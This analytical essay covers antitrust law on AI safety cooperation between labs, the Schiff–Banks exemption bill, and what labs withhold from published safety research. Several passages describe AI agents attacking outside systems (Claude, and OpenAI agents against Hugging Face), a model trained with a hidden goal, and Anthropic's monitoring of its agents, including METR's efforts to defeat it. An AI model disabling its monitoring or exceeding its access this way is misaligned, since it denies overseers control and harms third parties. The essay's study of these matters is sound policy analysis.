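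The September talks were mainly about rules for safety work. They did not involve safety research or the kind of commercial defense seen in the April exchange. If the body starts collecting incident reports, threat information will also pass through it.

### Why antitrust law applies to talks between competitors

Customers benefit when competing companies make their decisions separately. Suppose one lab plans to release a model in March because it fears that a rival will release one in April. If it learns that the rival won't be ready until September, it can wait until August and keep selling its old model. Customers then get the new model five months later, even though neither company has promised anything. Labs can reveal this kind of information by accident in safety talks, since a warning about an unreleased model's dangerous abilities also shows competitors how advanced the model is.

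The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts usually judge agreements in one of two ways. They treat plainly anticompetitive conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

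Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when there is an agreement. A lab that publishes a safety method makes that decision alone, and its rivals can use the method, ignore it or try to improve on it. A lab can also delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November 2026. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to wait together, that would have been a joint restriction on output, which Felstead describes as a standard example of what the Act was meant to prevent.

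He applies this distinction to the promise in OpenAI's old Charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it. The decision to stop might be OpenAI's alone. But the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stopped making a competing product.

| What the labs do | Is there an agreement between competitors? | How a court would probably treat it |
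|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety method | No | Outside Section 1 |
| Delay a model whatever rivals do | No | Outside Section 1 |
| Test each other's models | Yes | Rule of reason |
| Exchange warnings about attacks under agreed terms | Yes | Rule of reason |
| Agree to delay their models | Yes | Possibly illegal *per se* |
| Agree on prices | Yes | Illegal *per se* |

In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff usually has to show first that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer with its benefits, such as a better product or a lower cost. The plaintiff can then try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm to competition, and the court weighs the remaining harms and benefits. Two labs that test each other's models have a fairly good defense, because customers get better-tested products and the labs go on competing. They could reduce the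 legal risk further by giving the results to an outside evaluator who removes commercial details.

Joint delays are harder to defend even by this more lenient standard, because preventing a disaster benefits the public but doesn't obviously promote competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition made AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

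### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Labs already have several ways to make cooperation legally safer, though each leaves gaps:

| Existing route | What it offers | Its weakness for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for qualifying joint research, and damages limited to actual losses | It excludes agreements that restrict output |
| A review by the Justice Department or an opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agency's view of a particular plan | It often takes months |
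| General guidelines from the two agencies | An explanation of how they judge cooperation | They withdrew their guidelines of 2000 in December 2024 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | It was written for ordinary cybersecurity and may not cover other AI risks |

The limit on damages is valuable because people who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their losses.

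The 2015 act is also a precedent for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal rule that protects defined kinds of cooperation between competitors. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that legitimate sharing did not raise antitrust problems, but their statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed the act's antitrust exemption 20 months later. Just Security suggests that the act may have changed little about what was legal. It gave companies more certainty, which is what supporters of a safe harbor for AI want.

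### Whether the law deters cooperation

Just Security considers antitrust fears a central reason that labs don't cooperate more, and employees of leading developers often give the same explanation in private. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may need to call a colleague at another company the same day, but the researcher's own company lawyers can't easily approve the call without studying the facts. Busy researchers may not bother to ask. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action.

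The article discloses that its writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the offices of the senators behind the later bill, so they are not neutral. It also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may hold the labs back. Legal caution is a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not help its competitors, so private complaints about lawyers can't show how much cooperation a clearer law would produce.

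OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a different view on 15 September. He told reporters that the company did not think the three labs needed an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. He compared the talks to safety cooperation among airlines. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

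The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies need more legal protection for some kinds of cooperation than for others. They can probably write testing standards and exchange warnings under existing law, but a joint slowdown is much riskier. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a joint slowdown.

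The labs' conduct fits this division. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, though Felstead suggests they may have kept to released models because unreleased ones would attract more scrutiny. The Forum's members have discussed how to detect copying but not how to counter it. One possible countermeasure is giving a new model only to trusted customers at first. Just Security notes that this works only if every lab with a comparable model does the same, since a copier needs access to just one, and an agreement to do so could look like an illegal restriction on output.

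AI companies risk private lawsuits. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made one, but a company may still spend a lot of money showing that in court.

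### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), known as S. 5105, on 23 July. It would protect cooperation between two or more organizations outside the federal government if they were dealing with one of six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization that one of them controls, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
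- AI gives substantial help to someone developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or people lose control of that infrastructure, with a likely serious effect on security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI without human direction, creating a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
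- Someone could gain unauthorized access to AI, and this creates a substantial risk of one of those outcomes or serves one of the four countries.

A lab could therefore share a method for detecting models that deceive their supervisors, since deception can undermine human control. A method for making chatbots flatter users less would probably not qualify for the exemption. But a lab can usually publish that kind of research, and publishing needs no exemption.

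The Senate bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information and assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff, if they acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, again exclusively to deal with such a risk. Conduct would still count as exclusive if an insubstantial part of it had other purposes. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

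Suppose three labs find that their next models can improve their successors with almost no supervision, and agree to stop training for 60 days. Under the bill, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the pause. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a pause. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn about the pause unless the labs announced it.

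The exemption is an affirmative defense, so if a customer sued, the labs, not the customer, would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Internal messages showing that one lab wanted the 60 days to catch up with the others could defeat this defense. A lawyer could therefore still advise against a pause that served both safety and business, as many pauses would.

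The exemption for exchanging information does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up a market, monopolize it, organize a boycott or exchange information about prices or costs. The sponsors' summary presents most of these exclusions as applying to the whole bill, but the text applies them only to the part on information and assistance. Joint delays are instead subject to the exclusive-purpose test and the notice requirement. The summary also describes advance notice as required before "any coordinated action", but the text requires it only for delays and other limits.

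Private lawsuits over conduct outside the exemption could continue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defense. The court could stop even companies that had acted sincerely if the government showed that their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, as might happen if a pause by the three most careful labs let a reckless competitor take the lead.

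### The bill's place in the defense legislation

Schiff and Banks first proposed the exemption as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which they filed on 13 July, ten days before introducing S. 5105. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", the usual wording for one that senators have filed but not adopted.

S. 5105 gives companies stronger protection than the earlier amendment did in two ways. The amendment protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, while S. 5105 also explicitly protects agreements to delay. The amendment also removed the exemption whenever the Attorney General decided that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Under S. 5105, the companies could instead defend their conduct in court.

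Reports in September differed on what had happened to the amendment. On 15 September, Bloomberg cited an unnamed person who said that Congress had added the proposal to a defense bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, though the headline described only an attempt. Both could be true if negotiators had agreed to include it in a version that the Senate had not passed.

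The exemption had not become law by mid-November because the defense bill had not passed. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), dated 15 October, compared the House bill with one that had passed only a Senate committee. On 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the defense bill.

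It is unclear whether negotiators kept the exemption in their drafts. The House sponsors introduced their own bill the day after the House passed its defense legislation, which is weak evidence that that legislation did not contain the exemption. Their bill, H.R. 9914, had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. Both separate bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

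The administration has shown little sympathy for the labs' wider request, which it called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's October headline. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In 2024 Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation, so he may be more open to clearer guidance than to an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

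### Labs and researchers outside the group

Members-only sharing can strengthen companies that are already large. If the Forum's members warn each other about a jailbreak, a startup with a similar model stays vulnerable, and its customers may conclude that only the biggest labs are safe. Academics can't check the members' claims or build on their findings. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

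Common standards could harm competition more than private warnings. If certification cost $5 million per model, it would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 25 per cent of annual revenue for a startup earning $20 million a year. A standard could also require developers to monitor how people use a model after its release. Companies that keep their weights private can do this, but makers of open-weight models can't, however carefully they test their models before release.

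Supporters of the bill reply that it would help small companies most. It covers any two organizations outside the federal government, so startups and universities could use it without joining the Forum. Just Security argues that legal uncertainty is a bigger obstacle for startups, which can't easily afford to have lawyers review every exchange. The sponsors list Google as a supporter, but also groups outside the frontier labs, such as Encode AI and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center.

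The bill would allow the large labs to include others but would not require it. The labs have a good reason to keep the details of a working attack within a small group, since each additional recipient could leak them. This reason mostly disappears once the affected companies have fixed the flaw, and the group could then publish what it learned. It hardly applies to standards. The three labs could publish draft standards and give academics, small companies and open-model developers a vote on them without telling an attacker anything useful.

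## What labs keep back

Labs decide for themselves which safety research to release. They have usually explained what they withhold about capabilities more clearly than what they withhold about safety.

### What the labs have said about publishing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes systems better at tasks in general, and Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish this work to avoid speeding up progress. Research on "alignment capabilities" develops training methods, such as RLHF and constitutional AI, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work, and includes interpretability.

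Anthropic was less definite about publishing safety work. It described a steady stream of safety research but did not promise to release all of it. It acknowledged that alignment methods are often "economically valuable", but gave no rule for publishing methods that help both safety and sales.

Anthropic was also cautious about showing what its models could do, even without publishing a paper, presumably because a demonstration can show rivals that something is possible. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

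OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less, but for safety and security reasons.

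The GPT-4 report did describe some safety methods. In one, GPT-4 checked answers against written rules, and training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. A rival could copy the rule-checking step, but couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from it without the rest of the training method.

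In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers to protect its lead in AI. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and its competitors built their language models on it.

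A six-month delay can make a paper much less useful to a competitor. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best public models. But the policy allowed some safety research to be published, including unflattering results. DeepMind had published its disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, shortly before the newspaper's report.

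In 2026 all three companies showed outside evaluators more than they showed the public. They and Meta took part in a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigates their risks. That November, OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text, the kind of information it had left out of the GPT-4 report.

### Counts of published safety research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) collected the papers relevant to developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They found 80 papers in 31 months, an average of slightly less than one a month per company.

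A low count for some approach could mean the companies weren't working on it or weren't publishing their work. Delaney and Guest therefore also considered how much incentive the companies had to pursue each approach. They identified three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of more. One was safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave. Another was multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The third was research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem.

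That forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study in which it trained a model to pursue a secret goal and then challenged teams of researchers to discover it.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. This count can't be compared with the earlier 80 to measure growth, because it included Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, covered a longer period and used a wider definition of safety. Their more useful finding is that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while work on problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined.

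Paper counts also miss much of what labs release. DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders first appeared as a blog post, and Anthropic's Petri is software. A system card, which reports a new model's tests and known risks, might not be counted either. Counting gives a minor experiment the same weight as a method that every lab adopts, and it cannot show what share of a lab's safety research goes unpublished.

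### Why safety work stays private

Labs have an obvious reason to keep a method secret if it improves a product. OpenAI described InstructGPT's data and training in detail but published no comparable paper about ChatGPT, a related and far more successful model. Some interpretability researchers also hold back findings that might help others build more capable models.

A company may also want to keep an embarrassing result quiet. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse. It had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this, telling the newspaper that DeepMind publishes papers about security flaws after giving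 the affected company time to fix them.

Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews several damaging admissions in a document the company published in August 2026. Anthropic admitted, for example, that it had trained directly on misaligned behavior while producing a model, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

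A company can also disclose an incident but describe it favorably. After Claude attacked outside systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

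Labs also withhold details that would help attackers. In its August report, Anthropic described how it monitors its own use of Claude. About half of the text that Claude's agents processed passed through one of the monitors, and a second stage removed false alarms and sent about 50 cases a week to researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the private version of the report. It wanted to keep them out of search engines and also out of training data, because a future model trained on them could use them to switch off its own monitoring.

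A lab can keep such a weakness private and still get help with it. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Finally, some work stays private because nobody has time to write it up. Preparing research for publication takes a lot of effort, as the editors of Distill found, and a safety researcher at a lab usually has another model to test. Informal formats such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and DeepMind's progress reports help by letting researchers release small results and failures without preparing a full paper. Companies rarely give lack of time as a reason, so outsiders can easily assume that a company is deliberately withholding work it hasn't finished writing up.

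### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of what readers of the public version miss, because METR read both that version and a fuller private one. In one part of the report, Anthropic argues that Claude was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior, because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned in every situation. The company also expected its safeguards, including monitoring, to prevent most of the harm from a model that was misaligned only in some situations.

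Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the private version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

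The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that relied only on the public report to decide whether to build similar monitoring would probably have overestimated Anthropic's. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

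By then METR had gained much wider access for its next assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and a place to work. 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic did keep the right to remove non-public information.

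Anthropic used that right extensively in November. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because very fast progress could leave people too little time to understand new models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR couldn't clearly describe some of the missing evidence without revealing it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

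In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. At that speed, a year's progress takes about 6.1 months, compared with 6 months at a factor of 2. The public wording was consistent with a factor just below 2, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

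The difference may have affected a safety decision. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

METR had reported fewer problems with missing evidence earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risks of AI agents the companies used internally. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

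The subject of the November assessment probably explains much of the change. Evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's research is safety evidence, but it may also show a competitor how to speed up its own. Anthropic's 2023 reason for withholding capability research therefore applied to some of the best evidence about risk. A company that wanted to stay ahead could give the same reason, and outsiders can't judge whether safety or competition mattered more because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

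### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the Journal that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

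The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak also wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no more details. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

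OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. It called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work requires a high degree of trust, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an investigator can still send a document without the required approval, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. An outsider cannot know what happened without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them.

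About five weeks later, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors, which fits its claim that it had no objection to outside scrutiny but doesn't show that the dismissals were fair. The dismissals could also make the remaining staff reluctant to speak informally to evaluators, who may depend on such conversations to learn which internal documents to ask for.

### What rivals can learn from public documents

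Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that to use a rival's safety method well, a lab needs enough detail to reproduce it on its own systems and find out whether it works there. Cotra, who works at METR and often talks to researchers at AI companies, reports that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. Researchers read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but these documents seldom give enough detail.

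Companies publish results on alignment tests, but Cotra notes that outsiders often can't tell whether training made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on the tests. A method that works can also be less useful if a lab deploys it only partially. Suppose a paper shows that a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions in the activity it checks. If the lab that built it monitors only half of its agents' activity, and harmful actions are spread evenly, the monitor catches about 45 per cent of them.

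A rival that knows only the 90 per cent figure may trust its own copy of the monitor too much and let its agents do riskier work. A more skeptical rival may not adopt the monitor. In the first worked example, reducing the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points was worth 5 to a rival, so it adopted the precaution once a published method had cut the cost to 4. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the method would do nothing on its own systems, the precaution is worth only 2.5, and the rival skips it. Good evidence from deployment could change that decision even if the cost stayed at 4.

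Cotra also argues that publishing this evidence would let scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees from moving fast, help set safety standards. They could also check whether an evaluator had done a good job. She has a professional interest in the argument, since METR carries out the kind of investigation she recommends. METR doesn't publish everything either. Its report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

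Labs could publish much of the missing evidence without helping attackers. A company can report how much of its agents' activity it monitors, how often the monitor misses misbehavior planted by testers, and how many of its alarms are false, without revealing how to switch the monitor off. When a company does remove evidence, METR states when the removal affected its conclusions, which warns rivals not to copy a safeguard based on the public report alone.
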